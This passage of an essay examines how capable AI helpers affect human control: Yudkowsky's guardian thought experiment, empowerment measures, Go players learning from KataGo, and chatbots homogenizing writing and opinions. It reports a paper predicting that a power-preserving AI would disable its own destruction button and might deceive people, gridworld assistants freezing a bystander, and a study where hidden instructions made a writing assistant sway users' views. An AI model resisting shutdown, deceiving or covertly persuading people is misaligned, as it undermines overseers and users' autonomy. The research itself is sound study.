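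If an AI looks over the possible outcomes and picks one before you act, how much you end up with no longer depends on your effort. Someone might object that the laws of physics had already settled the amount, with or without the AI. Yudkowsky answers that you are part of physics, so your effort is one of the physical causes that determine the amount.

Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which the AI gave you $1,000,000 because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The gift, your work and the final sum are the same as before, but he thinks this AI has taken the steering away from you. He admits that this is awkward for an AI that wants to help, since people may object to how it reached a decision even if they have no complaint about what it did. He answers that people care how some things come about. Someone looking for a cure for cancer doesn't mind who finds it or how,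 but she may mind a great deal whether she made her own fortune.

A simpler test, suggested by a reader, is to consider what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. This avoids much of the awkwardness. Another reader added that the results should differ in proportion to the difference in what you did. If Ruth's guardian just finds her a good Portuguese teacher, extra study will take her further. If it has decided exactly how good her Portuguese will be by June, it can find her a worse teacher whenever she is going to study harder. She might get the same teacher in both cases, but with the fixed target, her extra hours would gain her nothing. In principle she could discover this by changing how much she studies, though a guardian that anticipated the experiment could spoil it.

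Strong help can also make people stop trying, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate danger. He mentions parents who leave their children so much money that the children never become strong. Either danger can occur without the other. A secret $250 top-up will leave you working as hard as ever, although your work no longer affects your final balance. If you receive a flat million instead, your work still adds to your balance, but you may be tempted not to bother. Secrecy would protect people's motivation, but Yudkowsky rejects it because they would then only believe they were steering their lives.

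### Counting control in bits

The difference between the top-up and the flat gift can also be put as a number. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a general measure of how much control an animal, person or robot has, one that would not require a list of what it needs. They took a hint from the board game Othello, where players improved once they began to seek positions that gave them more possible moves. Counting moves is too crude, however, because different moves may lead to the same result. They defined empowerment as the largest amount of information that an agent's next few actions can carry about what it will sense afterwards:

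E = max I(A; S), taking the maximum over every way of distributing probability p(a) among the actions

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], summing over all actions a and all later states s

Here p(s|a) is the probability of a later state given an action, and p(s) is the overall probability of that state. The mutual information, I(A; S), is how much an observer would learn about the action, on average, from seeing only the later state.

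Suppose your possible actions are working and idling, and the later state is your final balance. Under the top-up policy, the balance is $1,000,000 either way, so nobody could tell from it whether you had worked or idled. Both p(s|a) and p(s) equal 1, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0 and your empowerment is 0 bits.

Under the flat gift, each action leads to its own balance, so p(s|a) is again 1. If you are equally likely to work or idle, p(s) is ½ for each balance, log₂ (1/½) is 1, and the result is 1 bit. This is the maximum. If you worked nine times out of ten, the result would be only about 0.47 bits. When chance plays no part, you can find the maximum directly by taking log₂ of the number of histories that an observer could tell apart. One possible history gives 0 bits and two give 1 bit.

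The dispute about what to hold fixed remains, because the 0-bit figure assumes that the AI's gift responds to your choice. If we start counting after the AI has paid $250 and left, working leads to $1,000,000 and idling to $250, so you have 1 bit. If the AI instead waited until the end and then made up the shortfall, there would be no doubt, because your choice would clearly come before the gift. The calculation also covers only money, so it leaves out things like the orchard a woman would have after spending those years planting it, whatever the AI did to her balance.

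Empowerment depends on what a person can perceive. Klyubin and his colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive any effect of the firing, this control does not add to your empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) say the measure covers both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. A guardian could therefore raise Ruth's empowerment just by showing her what her choices had done.

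### Why more bits can be worse

The measure takes no account of what people value. You would have 1 bit of empowerment if an AI let you choose between $1,999,750 and $1,000,000, and also if it let you choose between two dollars and one. Klyubin and his colleagues recognised this, and describe a creature that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. If evolution favoured empowerment, it would keep both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash was useless.

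This becomes a practical problem if engineers tell a machine to maximise someone's empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that such a machine may give the person influence that is worthless to her. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her use seven switches unrelated to them. At each move she can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices, so three moves give her 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot freezes the switches and lets her reach any goal. She can reach one of the four goals at one of three moments, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore block her goals and give her the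 switches.

### An intervener who never has to act

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, also imagined someone who makes sure of a result in advance. He was attacking the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have avoided it. Suppose Black wants Jones to sack an employee but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and he will step in only if it becomes clear that Jones is going to keep her. Jones sacks her for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

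Jones could not have avoided sacking her, yet he seems just as much to blame as if Black had never existed. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains why Frankfurt needed Black. In an earlier version, someone threatens a man to make him do what he has already decided to do. The threat does not influence him, so he still seems responsible, but he could have defied it if he had been willing to accept the consequences, an option Black takes away from Jones.

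Jones can still be responsible, because responsibility depends on what actually led Jones to act, and Black had no part in that. But Jones doesn't control the outcome, because Black would have ensured the same one if Jones had decided differently. We therefore can't infer which way Jones was inclined from whether the employee keeps her job.

The same distinction helps with the top-up. People who hold the gift fixed are right that you earned $999,750 by your own work and deserve the credit for it, but people who hold the policy fixed are also right that your work did not affect how rich you ended up. You still control how you spend your days. In that respect you are better off than Jones, because the AI would have let you idle, whereas Black would have made Jones act.

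Not everyone accepts Frankfurt's argument. One reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the flicker of freedom, is that Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a moment of hesitation. Jones could have given a different sign, so he did have an alternative. This may rescue the principle about responsibility, but it does little to help anyone who wants to steer their life, since the employee would lose her job whatever sign Jones gave. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, by a philosopher who thinks freedom is compatible with determinism, argues that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the ordinary view. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control.

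If Frankfurt is right, a guardian that behaved like Black could guarantee all the main results of Ruth's life, and she would still deserve praise or blame for what she did. So the fact that she deserved it would not be evidence that she had been steering her life.

### Training an assistant to stop in time

Researchers have begun to use empowerment as a training goal, hoping AI can help people without first guessing what they want. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied it to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start well but then write a long block that does the wrong thing, and the programmer has to fix it.

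The Empower method takes finished programs, cuts each one off at a random point, and uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to estimate how predictable the following text is. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch that stays predictable enough, and then to stop. The reasoning is that a programmer has little influence over how the program turns out when she types something entirely predictable, so the assistant should write that part and leave her the next real decision.

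Eighteen people tried the assistant, Empower, in a double-blind study. Each worked on a coding problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. The other assistant was the same language model without the special training, limited to short suggestions. Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would enjoy using Empower more. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of Empower's suggestions, against 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. Empower also interrupted them less, with about 208 suggestions per person against 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. In simulations where another language model played the programmer, training with Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a more ordinary kind of training.

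These results suggest that people like an assistant that stops at the right point. They don't show that the programmers had more control over anything beyond the code in front of them, or that they became better programmers. The participants may also have just liked getting fewer and shorter suggestions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test that comes closer to measuring lasting ability. A simulated student asks for guidance without the answer, and the assistant scores well if it helps without giving the answer away. Because the student is simulated, the test can't show whether a real student would learn.

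Empower would be dangerous for a superintelligence to copy. The assistant stops where its estimate of the next text becomes uncertain, and Ellis and his colleagues deliberately did not show the model making that estimate the problem the programmer was trying to solve. A mind that knew Ruth thoroughly might find nearly everything she does predictable. If it followed the same rule, it would write her letters, choose her holidays and perhaps decline her invitations, leaving her only the few decisions it could not foresee. She may care about making some of the predictable decisions herself, just as a mother who is certain to name her daughter after her own grandmother still wants to choose the name.

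### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that gives one person more control may take it from somebody else. A manager's scheduling assistant might reserve every good meeting room and leave the rest of the staff to meet in the corridor. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a simple simulated five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each try to reach changing goals while boxes get in their way, and an AI assistant learns to help the user. The researchers counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each level of ability and trained assistants with two different aims.

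| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses power when the aim is the user's empowerment | Bystander loses power when the aim is the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no reason either to harm the bystander or to spare him. One occupied the square he was trying to reach. Another left him trapped in a corner because freeing him would not have helped the user. When the assistants could freeze him, those trained to serve the user's goal did so repeatedly, apparently because his movements got in the way. Those trained to maximise the user's empowerment rarely had that incentive. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because these assistants assumed he would keep moving when they calculated her prospects.

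A more capable assistant did not always make things worse for the bystander, so the choice of goal matters at least as much as the assistant's ability. The figures come from toy worlds, and an assistant that moves boxes at random is a generous baseline because it may sometimes free a bystander by accident. But the mechanism is easy to recognise outside these toy worlds.

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. In 106 layouts where an assistant devoted to the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's, the researchers trained another assistant to maximise the sum of both. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer of her goals. Somebody also has to decide how much each person should count, and the equal weights in this experiment were only one option.

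*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an answer to both that problem and the worthless switches. The AI would consider many goals that a person might have and estimate how likely she would be to reach each one if she tried. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of k goals she chooses has log₂ k bits of power. If the goals are to end up with $1,000,000 or with $1,999,750, the top-up again gives 0 bits and the flat gift gives 1 bit. Switches that serve no goal add nothing to this measure.

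The formula gives the most weight to people with the least power when it combines everyone's scores. At one setting, the AI could not take away a person's last choice between two options, even if doing so would give unlimited power to three others who had started with the same choice.

Heitzig and Potham have proofs and small models but no trained system. They predict that an AI designed to protect human power would avoid giving people too many options and would sometimes ask them to confirm an order. In one of their models, where people give the wrong order a tenth of the time, it asks once before obeying. It would usually let people pause it, but in most versions of their model it would disable the button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently reduce what people could achieve. It might also deceive people about one another if the truth would make them cooperate badly.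 By Pettit's standard, such an AI could still be a master, since people could interrupt it but not get rid of it.

### Stable rules in place of case-by-case help

Yudkowsky's own proposal starts from legal precedent. At his Orthodox Jewish school he had disliked the idea that medieval rabbis would always be wiser than modern ones, and he assumed that judges follow precedent out of the same respect for the past. He later learned that they also follow it so that people can sign contracts and make plans knowing how courts will rule. A judge who tried to reach the best result in every case would make planning harder for everyone else.

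He suggests that a superintelligence might help people in a similar way. It would give them a world with better rules, "stable and understandable enough that people can manipulate them", instead of adjusting each person's life. People pray to gods for exceptions, but engineers learn how gravity works and build aircraft that fly without needing an exception to it.

Such a rule resembles the flat gift. Suppose the guardian had changed the world so that damaged nerves always grow back. Ruth would have recovered along with everybody else, without anyone deciding how her life should go, and she would never need to please the guardian to get her next dose. But the rule would protect her only as long as the guardian could not quietly suspend it. Heitzig and Potham offer some separate support for binding rules. They predict that an AI that maximises human power would make binding commitments about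 its behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. Their proof assumes a perfectly rational person, though, and real people can only plan around commitments they understand.

A reader of *Free to Optimize* objected that the improvements people want concern things like health, fairness and safety, which have no simple physical definition. A rule against violence has to distinguish assault from surgery, boxing and rough play between brothers. Rules that drew all these distinctions might be complex enough to amount to a mind. People would then live under an alien intelligence pretending to be a law of nature. The reader thought they might cope better with something that at least seemed like a person, because human brains are good at predicting people.

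Yudkowsky replied that it matters whether people can predict the rules, not whether a physicist would call them simple. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but most people find the judge easier to predict because they think much as the judge does. Yudkowsky added that a mind much smarter than ours would be harder to predict even in this sense. So his reply helps only if the rules follow human thinking closely enough for people to apply them without asking the superintelligence.

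He concedes that existing legal systems already fail this test, since nobody can know all the regulations. He would like a constitutional rule that one person must be able to read the entire law in a month, allowing for eight hours' sleep a night and regular breaks. Another reader objected that laws can be precise or easy to understand, but not both. A short code leaves many cases for someone to settle. If the superintelligence settled them at its own discretion, people would again have to guess what it would decide and ask it for exceptions.

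## Go players since machines surpassed them

Nobody has yet lived with a mind that is stronger than people at almost everything, but since 2016 professional Go players have worked with programs that play better than any of them. The programs give advice but have no authority over the players, so the players' game records help to show how a stronger mind affects people's thinking when it has no power over their lives.

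In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that surprised nearly every commentator. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A year later a newer version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, quote Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

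The gap between Go programs and human players has grown since machines took the lead. Professionals now train with the program KataGo. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026), the AlphaGo of 2016 would need a three-stone head start to play KataGo evenly. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. He had put his chances at about 10 per cent before the match.

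A stronger adviser might help players find better moves, lead each of them to try more moves that nobody has played before, or lead players as a whole to use a wider variety of moves. More novelty does not guarantee more variety. If ten bakers in a town each make a different bread, and a visitor persuades them all to switch to the same new rye, every baker has tried something new but the town has gone from ten kinds of bread to one.

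### Better moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because players seem to learn most from AI about the early stages. For each move, KataGo chose what it would have played in the same position, and estimated the chance of winning after its own choice and after the human's. The researchers then calculated a Decision Quality Index:

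DQI = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 54 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 51, the player scores 97. The researchers also allowed for differences between players, so that an influx of stronger newcomers would not look like general progress.

The quality of players' moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and rose sharply after it. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises another study of Go, in which the average move improved by more than half a percentage point within a year of a strong program's public release in 2017. The gain levelled off at about two points in under two years, and younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

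Players learned from KataGo and were also scored by it, so those who had picked up its habits would score well even if those habits were no better than the old ones. This matters less in Go than elsewhere, because KataGo beats everyone and so its evaluations of moves are presumably good. Bilalić and his co-authors describe a natural experiment that makes it unlikely that the timing was a coincidence. Korean professionals serving in the army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their colleagues outside did.

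Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the 2026 match, credited the same training for Shin Jin-seo's win. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said that without ten years of learning from AI, humans would have struggled even with a three-stone head start. Shin was more cautious and said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone head start.

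### New moves and copied moves

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues identified the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game on record. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first departed at move 10 had a Novelty Index of 50. The index tends to fall over time because each year adds more games that a new one might repeat, but it jumped after the strong programs arrived.

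Professionals' novel moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower for quality than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09. Shin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the novelty caused the improvement.

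The researchers tested whether the players had simply memorised the machine's moves. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, and nobody could have learned those by heart, because 99 per cent of games are already unique by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Finally, the researchers had a program play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the historical record, dated just before the machines arrived, so that a human who copied one of those sequences would no longer count as original. The jump in novelty hardly changed.

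Rote copying therefore can't explain everything. Players may have copied the machine's second choice, or a sequence not among the 600,000 moves. They may also have learned general habits from the machine and applied them in new positions. But people usually learn from human teachers in that way too, and a player who can use a borrowed idea where her teacher never showed it has gained some flexibility of thought.

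### Fewer patterns across all players

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the players as a group. Early in a game, the two sides often follow a standard pattern in a corner of the board that gives both a fair result. The researchers defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and counted how often professionals played each one from 2003 to 2021.

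Within a few years most of the previously popular patterns had almost disappeared. The pattern that became the most popular had hardly ever occurred before 2017, and its share soon reached 18.7 per cent. The new patterns were better balanced between the two sides, so players had learned something, but nearly all of them had learned the same thing. For 15 years the four most common patterns had together made up between 8 and 13 per cent of the total, but the share of the top four then rose to as much as 37 per cent.

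The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of all the shares:

HHI = Σ pᵢ²

The index for Go rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, as if players had gone from using 200 equally common patterns to using 20. Twenty equally common patterns would each have a share of 0.05, giving an index of 20 × 0.05² = 0.05.

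The best players converged the most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because the programs show which move is better but not why, and only very strong players can work out the reasons and the follow-up moves.

Each game now departs from earlier recorded games sooner, yet players as a whole use fewer corner patterns. Both can be true because Shin and colleagues compare the order of moves on the whole board, while Choi and colleagues compare single corners, and two players can combine familiar corner patterns in a new order. Professionals now also spend less time on corner patterns and more on the later stages of the game, which they cannot prepare with a program.

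Other influences made players more alike before AI did. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024, comparing only Black's first move and White's reply. Variety in these moves was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. It had been higher in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players. Beheim links the decline to a change in who plays whom, from many small groups to a few large ones, in which players settle on the same ideas sooner. A single respected player could also have this effect. In 1996 Go Seigen criticised one move in a popular opening, and professionals soon stopped playing it.

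The variety of first moves rose moderately after the machines arrived. The mix of openings changed rapidly in 2018, but the pace of change then returned to its earlier level, and no new families of openings appeared. Players in the 1930s invented far more radical openings without help from machines.

This doesn't refute Choi and colleagues, because two first moves reveal little about the next eight in a corner. Beheim also found that one main family of openings had fewer common continuations after AI than before it. The evidence that moves improved is strong, and there is good evidence that new moves appeared earlier in individual games, at least until 2021. There is no good evidence of a lasting increase in variety across all players, and in the corners it fell steeply.

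Some of that loss may be harmless. Programs that learned without any human games arrived at many of the openings people already used, so people and programs may both have been converging on good moves. Nobody needs to keep playing a losing pattern for the sake of variety. But if the programs share a blind spot, players who all study with them are less likely to find it.

### Style, enjoyment and Lee Sedol's retirement

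Shin Jin-seo starts each morning at a computer, where a blue spot marks the move that KataGo recommends, and tries to work out the reason for it. He calls this training "almost like an ascetic practice" in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). In a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, reported in the same piece, his moves matched the AI's 37.5 per cent of the time, against an average of 28.5 per cent for all players.

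He used to prefer fighting, but he deliberately made his style more like that of the programs, which play only to win. Asia Today's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간* reports that at an anniversary event in Seoul he said he had found their moves creative and fun, but that nobody should give up their own style to resemble AI. dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals as copying the suggested moves instead of developing a style. That is too sweeping if even the player nicknamed "Shintelligence" differs from the program's first choice on most moves, although many of those differences may be trivial.

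His second game against KataGo in 2026 included both kinds of play. For more than 50 moves he followed a pattern that AI had introduced, without making a mistake, and this settled a quarter of the board. He had said he would avoid fighting as much as possible, but in the middle of the game he took an opportunity to cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two, although the program calculated that he was more likely to win by playing safe. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he first checked that he had enough time left to fight, and the cut secured his advantage.

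ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* dates Lee Sedol's retirement to November 2019. Gwern.net's *‘AlphaGo’ directory* lists an interview he gave to the news agency Yonhap that year. The title gives his reason for quitting as being "unable to win over AI Go players". AlphaGo had no power over him and took no part in human tournaments. He remained free to compete, but AlphaGo's existence seems to have made competing pointless for him by diminishing what he could achieve. Yudkowsky fears that the Minds would overshadow the Culture's humans in much the same way.

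Unlike Lee, many professionals carried on and played better. By March 2026 Lee himself was more hopeful. Human moves have always contained "a player's personality and emotions", he says in The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*, and because AI has neither, "the human game can continue". These remarks come from a few famous players and don't show whether most professionals enjoy the game more or less than before.

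### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

KataGo can show Shin Jin-seo the best move but leaves him to guess the reason. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find the ideas behind a machine's choices and teach them to people. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had rejected, and looked for a simple pattern in the numbers that was stronger along the preferred line:

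minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the program's numbers for the positions at step t of the preferred and rejected lines. The vector v gives each number a weight, and minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, leaves most of the weights at zero. Where AlphaZero had chosen a line because that line avoided something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

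Each v was a candidate concept. The researchers tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero lacked the concept and could learn it from examples, and discarded the 97.6 per cent of candidates that failed. They removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because human games seemed to contain the same idea already.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

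| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster brought his bishop out to a natural square. AlphaZero put it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pushed pawn leaves Black's king slightly exposed, which makes up for the seemingly wasted move, and White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. Chess teachers tell students not to make such exchanges. A player who learns when that rule fails gains an option she would previously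 have dismissed.

The study is far too small to show how well grandmasters in general would learn. It also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players, or the solutions may have taught them only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept. The scoring also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so if a grandmaster had used the new idea to find a different but equally good move, it would have counted as a mistake.

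### What Go leaves out

Serious Go players all want to win, and as Dean points out, the game has a single reward, which comes at the end. KataGo can therefore score every move in a way that all players have reason to care about. Ruth's guardian could not score a year in Lisbon this way until somebody decided what would make the year a success. Ruth might be lonely there and still be glad that she went. When Go players converge on a pattern because it wins, they give up little that they wanted. But if millions of people adopted a guardian's favourite way of life, many would also be adopting its opinion of what matters. Something similar may already be happening to the writing and opinions of chatbot users.

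A player can also check the advice. If Shin Jin-seo doubts a recommended move, he can try another one against KataGo, see what goes wrong, and repeat the experiment as often as he likes. Ruth can't do this with the guardian's advice, because she will be fifty-two only once. If she follows it and stays at the nursery, she will never find out how the year would have gone otherwise. She therefore has much less chance to learn from the guardian's reasons and must take more of its advice on trust.

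A Go player who ignores KataGo can lose to rivals who have learned from it. Shin Jin-seo says that he has to follow AI's directions "to some extent", and the professionals who lost access to AI in the army fell behind the others. Very good advice can therefore become hard to refuse even if the adviser has no power. A guardian's advice might put Ruth under the same pressure if every other nursery followed it. She would also face a pressure that Go players do not, because her guardian can cancel her ticket. KataGo can't stop a professional from playing the openings of the 1930s, though she will probably lose some games if she insists on them.

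## Chatbot users and the opinions, ideas and decisions they hand over

A Go player can judge a program's advice by whether it helps win games, a goal all players share. People now ask chatbots whether a story is good, whether the death penalty is right and whether to write back to a former husband, but no comparable test settles these questions. The chatbots have no authority over the people who ask and cannot block their plans. If these people lose some autonomy or flexibility of thought, they do so by accepting help they mostly like.

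### Stories that get better and more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea to start from, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had had help. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness (roughly, how suitable the story was to become a published book) than stories by people who wrote alone. Access to a single idea raised novelty scores by 5.4 per cent and usefulness scores by 3.7 per cent.

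The AI most helped people who had scored low on a word test of inventiveness beforehand. With five of its ideas to draw on, they caught up with the most inventive writers, whom it hardly helped. Writers who had help did not rate their own stories any higher than unaided writers rated theirs.

To measure how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, a and b:

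similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two with nothing in common score about 0. The researchers multiplied the scores by 100 and compared each story with the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to that average, and access to five brought it 0.72 points closer. The unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points on this measure, so a single idea moved a story by about a tenth of the range.

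Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by taking the AI's idea but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories. Stories written with the AI's help were also about 5 per cent more similar to an AI idea than unaided stories were.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) gathers several other studies with the same pattern. In one, by Moon, Green and Kushlev, essays by people added between two and eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did. But GPT-4 wrote those essays by itself. Someone who gets an idea from a machine may still develop it in a new way, and later experiments suggest that the result depends a lot on when in the process the person uses the machine.

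In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors. Some people worked alone, some received both a metaphor and a short explanation from an AI, and others came up with their own metaphor and had the AI suggest only the explanation. The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the rest of its pool, so a lower number means more variety.

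| How people worked | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Own metaphor, AI explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI metaphor and explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |

The metaphors became clearly more alike when the AI supplied them, but their similarity hardly changed when people supplied their own and the AI polished the writing. When the comparison also included the explanations, both kinds of help made the entries more alike. AI polishing seems to leave people's ideas largely unchanged while pushing their wording towards a common style.

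Non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when they worked alone. The difference was no longer detectable when the AI supplied the ideas, but the experiment was too imprecise to show that it had shrunk. Among people with AI help, the most varied metaphors tended to come from the 84 of the 228 non-native speakers who had that help in their own language, though Dong and Yakura treat this result as exploratory. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. They also found the same dilemma as Doshi and Hauser, because a separate panel of 351 people rated individual writers as more creative when the AI had supplied the ideas.

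For *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people wrote stories without AI on one day and with it on the next, under three divisions of labour. Stories mixed more genres as the AI did more of the creative work, rising from an average of 3.45 without AI to 4.07 in the group that left most of the work to it. But the genre mixtures in that group also became more alike, with a similarity of about 0.59, compared with 0.53 without AI. Similarity did not rise significantly in the two groups where people still produced ideas and outlines. As the AI took over more of the work, fewer stories drew on the writer's own experience and more were fantasy, crime or science fiction.

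Some experiments found no loss of variety when people worked with AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's set-up, except that the plots came from an AI playing ten different characters, which produced 300 plots in total. Writers who received these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people without AI, and perhaps slightly more varied when they received only one plot each. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, of AIs and of both produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but gradually lost variety. The mixed networks began about as varied as the human-only networks and ended with the most varied stories.

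An AI playing characters is still no substitute for people. Dong and Yakura had three language models impersonate each of their participants, using the participants' real ages, education and first languages. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, and the most varied simulated pool reached only 75.3 per cent of the variety of people working alone. Increasing the randomness eventually helped one model, but about one in seven of its words was then gibberish. Varied prompts from a machine can keep people's stories varied, apparently because people still use the prompts differently.

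We therefore can't conclude that AI help makes people think alike. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. The narrowing shows up most reliably when many people start from the same source, much as Go professionals did with their corner patterns. Five plots that an individual would never have thought of may well widen what she can consider. Whether her thinking becomes more flexible depends on whether she weighs them against her own ideas, which she can't do if she asks the AI before she has any.

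### Sentences that bring opinions with them

Writing assistants that finish people's sentences are less conspicuous than a suggested story idea, and they can change what people believe as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans reply to an online post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw grey text appear after their own whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. The text came from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers gave it hidden instructions to argue to some participants that social media is good and to others that it is bad. At first the model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence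 to keep the model to its assigned view.

People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and an assistant critical of social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but it persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

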